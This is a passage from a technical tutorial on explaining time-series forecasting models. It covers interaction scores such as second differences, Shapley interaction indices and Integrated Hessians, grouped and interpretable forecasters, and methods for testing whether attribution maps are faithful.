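The temperature and the holiday flag each have a Shapley value of 3 in both P and R, although P multiplies the two inputs and R adds them. To tell such forecasters apart, we need a score for pairs of inputs.

### The second difference

To measure how inputs i and j act together, we make four forecasts and combine them into a second difference:

I(i, j) = f(both present) − f(without i) − f(without j) + f(without either)

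The interaction score of inputs i and j is the effect of i when j is present minus the effect of i when j is absent. In P, removing the temperature at hour 3 lowers the forecast by 6 when the flag is on and doesn't change it when the flag is off, so the pair scores 6. In R, the temperature adds 3 whether the flag is on or off, so the pair scores 0.

| Forecaster and pair | Both present | Without the first | Without the second | Without either | Second difference |
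|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, T3 and H3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Q, T3 and H3 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| R, T3 and H3 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2·max(A, B), two thermometers | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | −6 |

The thermometers get a negative score because together they add less than the sum of what each adds alone.

The score depends on the baseline. With a temperature baseline of 1, the pair in P scores 8 − 4 − 2 + 2 = 4. On a working day, the flag already equals its baseline of 0, so removing it changes nothing and the pair scores 0. A score of 0 on one day therefore does not show that the forecaster never combines the two inputs. Repeating the calculation over several days and baselines is safer.

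### Shapley interaction indices

The formula above keeps every other input at its actual value, but a third input may change how two others combine. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens proposed in 1999, averages the second difference over all groups S of the other players:

φᵢⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

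A common version then subtracts half of each pair's index from the Shapley value of each of its two members, which leaves their individual effects. For P, this gives 2 for the load, 0 for the temperature, 0 for the flag and 6 for the pair. For R, the same four values are 2, 3, 3 and 0. The thermometers get 6 each, and their pair gets −6. Because of this subtraction, all three explanations still add up to the forecast minus the baseline forecast.

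Pair scores distort effects that need three inputs. The forecaster from the previous section adds 6 only if the temperature is high at hours 2 and 3 and the flag is on. Each of the three pairs gets an index of 3, which makes 9, and each input gets an individual effect of −1 to bring the total back to 6. No input ever lowers this forecast, so the −1 is an artefact of stopping at pairs. Enouen and Liu (2025) prove in *INSTASHAP* that, for one family of indices, an index that stops at groups of k inputs cannot represent effects that need more than k.

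### Second-order gradients

If the network is smooth, we can also use second derivatives. The derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ measures how the gradient with respect to one input changes as the other input changes. For the temperature and the flag, it is 2 in P and 0 in Q and R. Like an ordinary gradient, it depends on the units and describes only small changes.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extended integrated gradients to pairs in a method called Integrated Hessians. The idea is to apply integrated gradients twice. The first pass gives each input a score, and the second explains that score in terms of all the inputs. For two different inputs, the result is

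score(i, j) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · [∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ] dα dβ

In P, the first pass gives the temperature 3, and the second pass splits that into 1.5 for the temperature itself and 1.5 for its interaction with the flag. The flag's 3 splits the same way. In R, the pair gets 0, so the method distinguishes the two forecasters. But its total for the pair in P is 3, not 6, and it gives the temperature an effect of its own, even though the temperature has no effect when the flag is off.

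Gradients can also miss redundancy. If the thermometers read 3 and 2.9, the second derivative of 2·max(A, B) is 0 all along the path from the baseline, so Integrated Hessians gives the pair 0. But the second difference is 6 − 5.8 − 6 + 0 = −5.8. Networks built from ReLU units, which output either 0 or their input, are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are also 0 almost everywhere. The user has to replace the ReLUs with a smooth approximation before applying Integrated Hessians.

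### The number of pairs

A window of 96 time steps and seven variables has 672 cells, which form 672 × 671 / 2 = 225,456 pairs. Computing one second difference for each pair takes 226,129 runs of the forecaster, and the Shapley index needs many more because it averages over groups. The cells also form about 50 million triples.

The problem is much smaller when the players are whole variables. Exact Shapley values for 14 variables already require a forecast for each of the 16,384 groups of variables, and those forecasts are enough to calculate the interaction indices of all 91 pairs.

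For cells, it helps to screen before scoring pairs. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, first measures how strongly each input interacts with all the others combined, which is its effect in the actual data minus its effect in an otherwise blank input. A second stage then scores pairs among only the 12 inputs with the strongest interactions. With a single baseline, the two stages would take about 1,400 runs for the 672 cells. The screen can miss an input that strengthens one partner and weakens another, because the effects cancel, so Oh averages absolute values over many baseline examples, which increases the number of runs proportionally.

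### Synergy, redundancy and switching off

A positive second difference in P shows synergy, because the temperature and the flag do more together than apart. A negative one is harder to interpret. Oh illustrates this with two rules for a pair of inputs between 0 and 1, replacing removed inputs with random values:

- The output is 1 if either input is above 0.5, and both are. Either input would have been enough, so they are redundant. The second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25.
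- The output is 1 only if both inputs are above 0.5, and just one of them is. The low input has switched the high one off. The second difference is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25.

The distinction matters to an operator because losing one sensor does little harm if two inputs are redundant, but if one input has switched another off, the forecast will jump when that condition changes.

Oh separates these cases by comparing an input's effect alone, in an otherwise blank input, with its effect in context. The result is one of six labels:

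| Label | Effect in context compared with effect alone | Example, with the effect alone and in context |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Both negligible | The flag in Q: 0 and 0 |
| Standalone | The same | The temperature in R: 3 and 3 |
| Amplified | Larger | The temperature in P on a holiday: 0 and 6 |
| Redundant | Smaller, and the other inputs make up at least half the loss | Thermometer A: 6 and 0 |
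| Gated | Smaller, and the other inputs do not make it up | The temperature in P on a working day, with a holiday as the baseline: 6 and 0 |
| Reversed | Opposite in sign | x in the function 2x − 3xz, with x = z = 1: 2 and −1 |

Oh tested the labels on tabular models trained on functions with known mechanisms. Interaction values alone never separated redundant from gated inputs. The labels were right for 74 percent of the redundant cases, 76 percent of the gated ones, and 86 to 88 percent of all cases. Applying the same rules to Shapley interaction values worked about as well, so the gain comes from the comparison and doesn't depend on which method computes the values. Oh's method was slightly worse than the Shapley index at finding which pairs interact.

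The taxonomy captures information that a single score misses. On real data, 45 to 57 percent of the pairs of inputs with nearly equal Shapley values received different labels. But the rule for redundancy could mislabel a forecaster's inputs, because it counts any effect of the other inputs as a replacement. In the gated example, the load at hour 4 contributes 2, less than half of the 6 that the temperature lost, so the label is correct. If that load were 8 instead of 4, it would contribute 4 and the rule would call the temperature redundant, although the load does nothing to replace it. Recent load has a large effect on most load forecasts, so a "redundant" label needs a second check on the specific pair.

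Redundancy can also come from the data rather than the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster computes A + B from the two thermometers, and both read 3. Replacing readings with 0 gives 6 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 0, so there is no interaction. If we instead estimate a missing reading from the other thermometer, removing one changes nothing, and the second difference is 6 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −6. Enouen and Liu use this second kind of removal, which measures the information the inputs share, whereas a fixed baseline shows how the forecaster's formula combines them. Anyone reporting redundancy should state which kind of removal they used.

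### Across variables and across lags

Two cells that interact in a forecaster can belong to different variables, lie at different time steps, or both. The three forecasters below each add one product to 0.5·L4. The temperature is 2 at hour 2 and 3 at hour 3, the flag is on, and all three forecasters predict 8.

| Product | What it could represent | Second difference, temperature and flag as whole variables | Second difference, hours 2 and 3 as whole hours |
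|---|---|---|---|
| 2·T3·H3 | Warm weather counts only on a holiday | 6 | 0 |
| T2·T3 | Heat that persists counts more | 0 | 6 |
| 3·T2·H3 | Earlier warmth counts only if a holiday follows | 6 | 6 |

Interaction scores miss any interaction between inputs that belong to the same player. Scores for pairs of variables therefore miss persistent heat, and scores for pairs of hours miss the holiday effect in P. Running both analyses separates the three cases here with few players, and second differences between cells can then confirm the exact lags. The attention weights between variables in a network such as iTransformer cannot replace these checks because they are not second differences.

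### Blocks of variables and time: GroupSegment-SHAP

Another way to reduce the number of players is to merge cells that seem to belong together. Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, build such blocks from the data:

1. They measure how strongly each pair of variables depends on each other in the training data, using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which also detects non-linear relations. A clustering algorithm then sorts the variables into groups.
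2. For each group, they look for the time step at which the distribution of values changes most, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. If a statistical test finds the change significant, they cut the window there and search both halves again.
3. Each combination of a group and a time segment becomes one player.
4. They estimate the players' Shapley values by adding blocks in random orders, with training averages in place of missing blocks.

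On the electricity transformer data, this reduced 672 cells to about 24 blocks. One group contained the oil temperature and a load series, and another contained the two environmental variables.

Kim and Park ran a deletion test on four datasets, and GroupSegment-SHAP did best on all of them. On the transformer data it scored 26.5, against 24.4 for the next best method. Grouping mattered more than segmentation on this dataset. In a separate run, the full method scored 25.9. Treating each variable as its own group lowered the score to 18.2, while using equal-length segments lowered it to 23.3.

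Kim and Park also planted patterns in artificial series with 12 variables and 100 time steps, then measured how much the cells each method marked overlapped with the planted ones. The overlap was 0.403 for GroupSegment-SHAP and 0.324 for the second-best method. They note that the planted patterns were groups of variables over time segments, so the test may favour their method.

Zhao and colleagues reached the opposite result when they included GroupSegment-SHAP in the TempShap test with signals centred on steps 9 and 17. The method placed the signals at 13.0 and 11.5, near the middle of the window, as a flat profile would, so it gave almost no information about timing. It also did not rank the two variables highest.

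The design of that test probably explains much of the failure, and each team tested on data that suited its own method. The values at each time step were independent of those at other steps, so the distribution never changed within a window and the segmentation had no changes to detect. The eight variables fell into two sets, correlated within each set, so the grouping would have merged each important variable with irrelevant ones. Real series usually have more structure, but a forecaster can depend on a particular lag even if nothing unusual happens there.

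GroupSegment-SHAP was also the slowest method in that comparison, at 64.2 seconds against 0.5 for TempShap, although it ran the forecaster least often. Building the blocks took most of its time. Judging from the run counts, the test covered 96 windows, so GroupSegment-SHAP took about 0.7 seconds per window. This is roughly consistent with the 0.47 seconds that Kim and Park measured on the transformer data.

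### What a block's score leaves out

Kim and Park want blocks to keep interacting variables together, but a block's score does not show whether its members interact. A block containing the temperature and the flag at hour 3 scores 6 in both P and R. Their stock market example has the same ambiguity. On a day before the S&P 500 fell 3.6 percent, the highest-ranked block, with a score of −0.009, contained the index's 10-day and 20-day moving averages over the most recent week. The forecaster might use the gap between the averages, their sum or only one of them.

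Grouping by dependence may also separate inputs that interact. HSIC measures whether two variables are statistically dependent in the data. At the resort, holidays may fall on both warm and cool days, so the holiday flag and the temperature would be nearly independent and fall into different groups, even though P multiplies them. Two thermometers would share a group, even if the forecaster only adds them. Dependence in the data is a better guide to possible redundancy than to synergy.

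Blocks still help narrow the search. With 24 blocks, only 276 pairs of blocks need testing for interactions. An average block on the transformer data has 28 cells, which form 378 pairs, so testing every pair inside the highest-ranked block is also practical.

### Forecasters that expose their structure

Some researchers instead build forecasters whose formulas show how the inputs enter. Barić and Horvatić (2026), in *Interpretable deep convolutional model for nonlinear multivariate time series in complex systems*, developed one called DCIts. It predicts each series as a weighted sum of past values:

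forecast for series n = biasₙ + Σᵢ Σ_ℓ α(n, i, ℓ) · (value of series i at lag ℓ)

A neural network computes the coefficients α separately for each window. One part, the Focuser, gives each combination of series and lag a number between 0 and 1 that keeps or suppresses it. Another part, the Modeler, gives it a positive or negative value, and α is the product of the two. Unlike attention weights, the coefficients can be negative and need not add to 1. To remove findings that depend on the random initialization, Barić and Horvatić train the model five times and show only coefficients whose average across runs is more than 1.95 times their standard deviation.

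DCIts had a lower error than IMV-LSTM on seven of eight artificial datasets and was slightly worse on the other. It also recovered most of the true lags, signs and sizes. For example, it estimated a true coefficient of −0.714 as −0.71.

Barić and Horvatić use "interactions" to mean the influence of one series on another, not the joint effect of several inputs. They let DCIts include squares and cubes of single cells but left out products of two different cells to keep the model compact. DCIts can still represent such products indirectly, because its coefficients depend on the window. As in RETAIN, however, the input that switches a coefficient on or off may get no credit.

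In one dataset used to test DCIts, series 3 follows series 1 at lag 4 when series 1 is above 0.5 at lag 5, and otherwise follows series 4 at lag 4. DCIts recovered both links, with coefficients of 0.665 and 0.800 against true values of 0.667 and 0.8. The coefficients fall into two clusters when plotted over many windows, which shows that something switches the sources on and off. Series 1 at lag 5 controls the switch but has no coefficient of its own in the equation for series 3, so a user would have to find it by checking which input values separate the clusters.

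In the same dataset, series 1 jumps between two average levels, 0.2 and 0.7. DCIts estimated the level at 0.196 in both states and made up part of the difference with a false coefficient of 0.49 on the series' own previous value. So far, the reliability of the coefficients has been tested only on these artificial systems, not on real data.

*Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) introduces GATSM, which restricts the formula further. It learns one function for each variable, such as a curve for how temperature affects the output, and uses the same function at every time step. An attention layer weights the time steps, and the output is the sum, over all cells and attention heads, of (weight of the time step) × (function of the cell's value) × (a fixed output weight). A user can plot every variable's curve and add up the contributions exactly.

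Variables can interact in GATSM only through the attention weights, which depend on all of them. In P, a holiday could raise the weight on hour 3, but within each attention head that weight multiplies every variable at that hour. This limits what the model can learn. The table compares GATSM with an ordinary Transformer on four of the eight datasets, using the share of variance explained (R²) for the first two and accuracy for the others.

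| Dataset | GATSM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Energy (R²) | 0.493 | 0.263 |
| Air quality (R²) | 0.583 | 0.711 |
| LSST, astronomical light curves (accuracy) | 0.570 | 0.679 |
| NATOPS, hand signals (accuracy) | 0.956 | 0.967 |

Kim and colleagues suggest that opaque models did better on air quality, rainfall, LSST and NATOPS because those datasets contain interactions that additive models cannot capture. On the small energy dataset, the additive restriction seems to have helped by preventing overfitting.

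This accuracy gap can serve as a rough test for interactions. Enouen and Liu recommend training an additive model on the same data. If it matches the forecaster's accuracy, Shapley values for single inputs are probably enough. If it falls well short, those values are likely to hide interactions, although the gap may have other causes, such as poor training. An equally accurate additive model may also rely on different inputs, so a stricter test is to train it to imitate the forecaster's outputs and check how closely it does.

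Additive models can also include terms for chosen pairs of inputs, each a function that a user can view as a heat map. A load forecaster could have one such term for temperature and day type, which would capture the weekend effect that a plain sum misses. With seven variables there are 21 possible heat maps, few enough for a person to look through.

### Interactions over time: survival models

The closest worked example of interactions that change over time comes from medicine. A survival model predicts a curve S(t), the probability that a patient is still alive at each future time t. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents SurvSHAP-IQ, a method that computes Shapley interaction indices separately at each time, so every input and every pair of inputs gets its own curve. For a forecaster, the forecast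 step would replace t.

They first checked the method on ten artificial survival functions with known formulas. In one, only one input's effect changed over time. The method gave that input a changing curve, the other inputs flat curves, and a pair that did not interact a value of 0. When an interaction changed over time instead, part of the change also appeared in the individual curve of one of the two inputs. A changing curve for a single input can therefore be a sign of an interaction.

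Langbein and colleagues then explained a survival model for 77 patients with uveal melanoma, an eye cancer. A small tumour and a low rate of cell division each raised the predicted survival, but their interaction was negative. They see this as a sign of redundancy. Another explanation is that a probability cannot exceed 1, so two favourable factors cannot both have their full effect.

This second explanation follows from one of their results. Survival models often add up effects on the logarithm of the hazard, which is the risk of dying at a given moment. They prove that even a model with no interactions on that scale has interactions when its predictions are expressed as hazards or survival probabilities. The same is true of forecasters trained on the logarithm of load. Suppose warm weather doubles a load of 100 megawatts and a holiday also doubles it, so together they give 400. The second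 difference is 400 − 200 − 200 + 100 = 100 megawatts, but 0 on the logarithmic scale. Both answers are correct, so an explanation should state which scale it uses.

Explaining the error instead of the forecast also creates interactions. Zhao and colleagues show that the squared error of an additive forecaster contains a term for every pair of cells. If Q forecasts 8 and the actual load is 8, the temperature and the load at hour 4 have a second difference of −24 in the negative squared error, although Q only adds them. The forecast itself is therefore the right quantity to explain when the question is how a forecaster combines its inputs.

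SurvSHAP-IQ's inputs are fixed facts about a patient, with no past window to search, so its curves only show when in the future a pair of inputs matters. The number of inputs is also a serious limit. Exact calculation is practical up to about ten inputs, and the most accurate approximation needs more model runs than there are interactions to estimate. If every cell in a window of 96 steps and seven variables were an input, that approximation would need over 225,000 runs per forecast.

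There seems to be no established method for finding which inputs act together in deep forecasters, and explanations usually cover only single inputs. For example, *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026) explains forecasts of market returns and trading volume by assigning one Shapley value to each past return and each past volume.

The survival method would be straightforward to apply to whole variables. Seven variables form 128 groups, and each run of the forecaster returns the whole horizon, so 128 runs with a single baseline would give an interaction curve over the forecast period for each of the 21 pairs. An operator could see, for instance, that temperature and the holiday flag interact strongly in the forecast for tomorrow afternoon and hardly at all overnight. Second differences between blocks of hours could then narrow down which part of the past was responsible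 for the interaction.

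## Testing an explanation before relying on it

Every method in the previous sections produces scores for any forecaster, even an untrained one, so a plausible map is not enough to rely on. A team can check an explanation in six steps:

1. State exactly what the explanation claims.
2. Plant a known signal and see whether the method recovers it.
3. Run deletion and keep-only tests, and compare the results with random and recency rankings.
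4. Repeat the tests with other baselines.
5. Retrain the forecaster from other random starting points.
6. Randomise the forecaster's weights and see whether the map changes.

### State the claim

An explanation can assign importance to an hour, a variable, a variable at a certain hour, or several inputs together. The test has to remove that same unit. Suppose a faulty map of forecaster Q gives the holiday flag at hour 3 a score of 6 and the temperature a score of 0, although the flag doesn't affect Q's forecast. The table shows how far Q's forecast of 8 moves when we test this map and the correct one.

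| Top-ranked cell in the map | Delete hour 3 | Keep only hour 3 | Delete that cell | Keep only that cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at hour 3 (correct) | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Holiday flag at hour 3 (wrong) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Both maps get the same good result in tests on whole hours, and only tests on single cells reveal the wrong one. The deletion test in *NVExplain* replaces every variable at the top-ranked past steps, so its pass rates support claims about time, the only kind the method makes so far.

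A claim about a combination needs the second difference from the previous section, because deleting two inputs together doesn't show how they combine.

The team must also test the same scores that it will report. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026), Kechyn explains a network that forecasts grocery sales for 174,685 combinations of shop and product. Adding up signed scores for single days gave promotions almost no credit for a product that was nearly always on promotion. Kechyn therefore reveals groups of inputs, such as trend and promotion, one at a time and records how the forecast changes. These contributions always add up to the forecast, but the split depends on the order, as it does for P's temperature and flag. The paper's deletion tests seem to rank single days by their Shapley scores, so they support those scores but not the split into groups.

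### Plant a signal and recover it

We can plant a signal by keeping the real input series and replacing the target with a known rule, such as 0.5·L4 + 2·T3·H3 plus a little noise. We then train the same kind of network on this target and explain its forecasts. We keep the real inputs because their correlations are part of what makes explanation hard. It also helps to include a decoy in the same hour as T3 and H3, such as a wind speed that varies a lot but has no effect on the target.

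The method fails if it gives high scores to every variable at hour 3, as the saliency maps in the 2020 benchmark by Ismail and colleagues did. Such a map can still show when something happened, but not which variable was responsible. The method also fails if it gives the decoy a high score or gives the flag a score of zero on a holiday.

A poor result can also come from the network. If its error is well above the noise, it hasn't learned the rule and the test is invalid. Or it may have learned a shortcut. In a set of artificial series by Baer and colleagues, described below, one class had a raised level over a long stretch, and the maps seemed to mark the points where the level changed instead of the whole stretch. Those points may be all the network needed. Altering the planted cells directly and checking whether the output changes can test this.

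A hand-written function avoids this doubt because its formula gives the correct explanation. But it is far simpler than a trained network, so a method that explains the function correctly may still fail on the network.

### Compare with simple rankings

A deletion score means little on its own, because removing almost any input moves a forecast. It should at least be compared with the score of a random ranking. In *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026), two explainers that learn masks, TimeX and TimeX++, did no better than random order in a deletion test on a classifier that bases its decision on a set of learned concepts. Both had found planted signals well in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, so success on one kind of network does not guarantee success on another.

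Forecasters also need a recency ranking, which orders the inputs from newest to oldest. Most load forecasts rely heavily on the latest hours, so any map that marks those hours as important will beat a random one. For series with a daily cycle, a ranking that puts the same hour on previous days first is also worth adding.

*NVExplain* does not compare its main method with a plain recency ranking. The method scores each past step by how much the network's internal state changed, multiplied by a weight that decays with age. On weather data, the resulting map concentrates on recent steps. It passed the deletion test for 96.3 percent of horizon steps, against 7.4 percent for a random ranking, but we can't tell how much of that gap a recency ranking would have achieved. A recency ranking might not have done well, since Zhao and colleagues found no consistent ordering by recency across their three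 kinds of forecaster.

The average over many forecasts can also hide failures. Kechyn compared the explanation's ranking with a random order on 30 sales series. In the deletion test, the explanation's ranking scored better by 0.217 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24 across series. In the insertion test, which starts from a blank input and restores the top-ranked inputs first, it scored better by 0.271, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Both differences are statistically significant. But if the differences follow a bell curve, random order would score better on nearly a fifth of the series in the deletion test and about a quarter in the insertion test. Kechyn rightly claims an advantage only across the population of series. Someone who relies on the explanation of one forecast should run the tests on that forecast.

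The result of a deletion test also depends on the size of the deleted pieces. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, compared two deletion tests on time-series classifiers, one that replaced the highest-ranked single points and one that replaced a whole stretch around the highest-ranked point. GradCAM, a relative of class activation maps, was among the best methods on the point test but scored comparatively low on the stretch test. A team that plans to report "Tuesday's evening peak" as important should test that explanation by deleting the whole peak.

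Deletion tests should use separate runs for inputs that raise the forecast and inputs that lower it, so that their effects don't cancel. A global ranking should be tested on windows that weren't used to produce it. Zhao and colleagues, for example, ranked cells on 24 test windows and ran the deletion test on the next 24.

An explanation fails this step if it doesn't clearly beat the random and recency rankings, or if deleting its lowest-ranked inputs changes the forecast as much as deleting its highest-ranked ones.

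### What to put in place of a missing input

All of these tests must replace each deleted input with some value, and every choice has a drawback. A load of zero would mean a blackout, which the network has probably never seen. The average load is an ordinary value overall, but at 4 a.m. it puts a spike in a quiet night. The forecast may then jump because the input is strange, and the test would count that jump as evidence that the deleted cell mattered.

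Filling the gap from neighbouring cells avoids strange inputs but can hide a real effect. If the temperature was 3 at hours 2, 3 and 4, the estimate for hour 3 is also 3, so Q's forecast stays at 8 even though Q multiplies that reading by 2. Testing one cell at a time this way gives nearly every hour of a smooth series a score close to zero. Deleting a longer stretch reduces the problem because fewer neighbours remain to fill it.

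*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, with examples and theory, that the choice of baseline strongly affects how attribution methods rank in deletion and insertion tests. Tests also favour methods that remove inputs the same way the test does. This is why IB-Forecast's mask scored almost perfectly, and why TempShap lost its lead when the test estimated deleted values from the remaining cells.

A reasonable minimum is to run the tests with three replacements: the training average, random draws from other windows, and an estimate from the remaining inputs. If the top-ranked variable's effect appears with all three, the choice of replacement is not producing it. If the effect appears only with the first, the forecaster may be reacting to an impossible input. If it disappears only with the third, another input probably carries the same information.

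The values that replace removed inputs can matter when computing an explanation as well as when testing it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* computed Shapley values using either zeros or the average training series as the baseline. The choice made little difference in most combinations of dataset and classifier. But for a classifier of hand movements, the average scored better on one evaluation measure and zeros scored better on another. For a classifier of starlight recordings, the better baseline depended on whether the test replaced values with a local or a global average. The number of segments the researchers cut each series into mattered more than where they cut it.

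### Tests that favour one class

An average score can also combine a good result on one kind of example with no result on another. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, tested five attribution methods on four datasets. Their score compares deleting the lowest-ranked time steps first with deleting the highest-ranked first. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. They then subtracted a penalty for differences between classes. With two classes of equal size, the result is the score of the lower-scoring class.

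For occlusion maps on the FordA dataset, the average score was 0.205 and the penalised score was −0.001, so the test gave about 0.41 for one class and about 0 for the other. The researchers suspect that classifiers learn to associate certain values with a class. If zeros resemble class 0, replacing inputs with zeros cannot weaken a prediction of class 0, however good the explanation is.

*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), a follow-up by the same team, used eight artificial datasets in which the location of the evidence was known. The classes differed only in the height or length of a feature such as a pulse or a wave. The maps matched the known locations better for class 1, which had the higher or longer feature, in seven of the eight datasets, but they did better on the deletion test for class 0 in six.

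| Integrated gradients, pulses of different height | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the known location (0 is random, 1 is perfect) | 0.188 | 0.284 |
| Deletion score with zeros (from −1 to 1) | 0.712 | −0.026 |

For single examples, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across datasets and classes, so a good deletion score was almost no help in judging whether a map had found the planted feature. Baer and colleagues point out that a network may use only part of the planted stretch, so the deletion test isn't necessarily at fault.

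All the evidence on class effects, and the comparison of Shapley baselines above, comes from classifiers. Forecasting models have no classes, but a similar bias seems likely because replacing inputs with averages pulls most forecasts towards the average. The test can therefore change an unusually high forecast a lot and an ordinary one hardly at all. Reporting results separately for high, ordinary and low forecasts, and for holidays and working days, would reveal any such bias.

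### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about what should replace a missing input. Interventional Shapley values use replacements chosen without regard to the remaining inputs, while conditional (also called observational) Shapley values use replacements that are likely given those inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on the purpose.

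In their health example, they trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, then computed Shapley values for those four variables and body mass index. The interventional value for body mass index was 0 because the model doesn't use it. The conditional value was nonzero because body mass index is correlated with variables the model uses.

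The case for being true to the model is strongest when someone wants to change a decision. A rejected loan applicant, for example, needs to know which inputs the bank's model responds to. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's top-ranked variables to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with interventional rankings than with conditional ones. This is unsurprising, because the test changes inputs one at a time, as interventional values do, but the effect of those changes is what the applicant needs to know.

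The strongest case for being true to the data comes from scientific discovery, where the model is used only to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from each correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional values spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. Sarpong and Commey cite a similar argument from risk management, where interventional values can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated inputs because they evaluate the model on combinations that never occur.

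*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious drawbacks in both conditional and interventional Shapley values. Conditional values need a second model of how the inputs relate, and interventional values require running the model being explained on inputs unlike its training data. For a forecasting model, the second model has to describe whole windows of several series, so its errors can be as hard to spot as the forecasting model's.

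A grid operator needs the interventional answer to find out how a faulty thermometer would change the forecast, while a planner needs the conditional one to decide which measurements contain information about load.

### Three small forecasters

This dispute is especially relevant to forecasting because neighbouring hours of a series are usually correlated. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (July 2026) argues that explanations should be true to the data. It proposes the criterion of DAG-faithfulness, named after the directed acyclic graph, a diagram of arrows with no loops. An arrow runs from an input to a forecast if the input still provides information about the forecast once all the other inputs are known. An explanation is DAG-faithful if the graph built from its scores above a threshold implies the same dependencies as the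 forecaster's graph.

Forecasters that agree on all data that can occur must therefore receive the same scores, and an input must receive a score of 0 if it adds nothing once we know the others.

The paper tests these conditions on an earlier value x₁ and a later value x₂ of one series. For the first two forecasters, x₂ = δ·x₁ plus random noise. For the third, x₂ = δ·x₁ exactly.

| Forecaster | Formula | Correct score for x₁ under the criterion |
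|---|---|---|
| f₁ | β·x₂ | 0 |
| f₂ | β·x₂ + γ·x₁ | Above 0 |
| f₃ | β·x₂ + γ·(x₂ − δ·x₁) | 0 |

In f₁, the earlier value affects the forecast only through the later one. In f₂, it also affects the forecast directly. On real data, the bracket in f₃ is always 0, so f₃ and f₁ give identical forecasts.

The mathematical argument concerns a score computed for x₁ alone while x₂ varies with it. The expected score is the average distance of x₁ from its mean, multiplied by |βδ| for f₁ and by |βδ + γ| for f₂. If γ = −2βδ, the two expected scores are equal, so the score can't distinguish a forecaster that uses the earlier value from one that doesn't. For example, both factors are 0.5 when β = 1, δ = 0.5 and γ = −1.

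The experiments gave these scores for x₁:

| Method | f₁ (should be 0) | f₂ (should be above 0) | f₃ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Plain gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT and WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

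No method clearly passes on all three. Dynamask comes closest, but only if 0.01 counts as detecting the effect in f₂. The paper counts the same value as a false alarm when TS-MULE, which fits simple local models to altered inputs, assigns it to f₁. With a threshold of 0.05, Dynamask would miss the effect in f₂ and TS-MULE would no longer have a false alarm on f₁.

The table doesn't support the abstract's broad claim that existing methods confuse direct effects with effects that pass through another time step when a series is correlated with its own past. KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and the gradient methods all separated f₁ from f₂, and failed only on f₃. Only ShapTime clearly gave x₁ false credit in f₁. The paper also states a theorem that both interventional and conditional Shapley values give x₁ credit in a forecaster like f₁. This is true of conditional values but not of interventional ones.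 Chen and colleagues show that for a linear forecaster, an input's interventional value is its coefficient times its distance from the average. The coefficient of x₁ in f₁ is 0, so its interventional value is also 0, which matches KernelSHAP's score of 0.00.

Whether the remaining case, f₃, counts as a failure depends on what we want to know. Its formula contains the term −γδ·x₁, so the forecast responds if x₁ changes alone. The gradient scores imply that γ and δ were both 0.5, which makes the coefficient −0.25. If a faulty sensor reads x₁ too high by 4, f₃'s forecast falls by 1 and f₁'s stays the same. KernelSHAP detects this real difference between the two forecasters. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) notes that users and regulators may care how a deployed model behaves on cases outside the real data. The paper proposes checking explanations on real data by changing one input while holding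 the rest fixed, and x₁ matters in f₃ under that check.

The criterion is partly justified here too. Training never penalised f₃ for its extra term, so the term may be an accident of the random starting point. A score for that term would not help an operator who wants to know what drives ordinary forecasts.

But the verdict on f₃ depends on x₂ being an exact multiple of x₁. With even slight noise, f₃ has the same form as f₂, the criterion gives x₁ an arrow, and KernelSHAP's 0.20 becomes a correct detection. In the exact case, as with the two matching thermometers, the later value x₂ also adds nothing once we know x₁. By the definition, neither input should then get an arrow, although the forecast plainly depends on them.

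### Retrain with other seeds

Two training runs of the same network could produce a pair like f₁ and f₃. Training the forecaster at least three times from different random starting points and comparing the explanations shows how much they depend on the starting point. It is a warning sign if the top-ranked variable changes between runs while the forecast error stays the same. The attention weights in the Panama load example varied similarly between runs.

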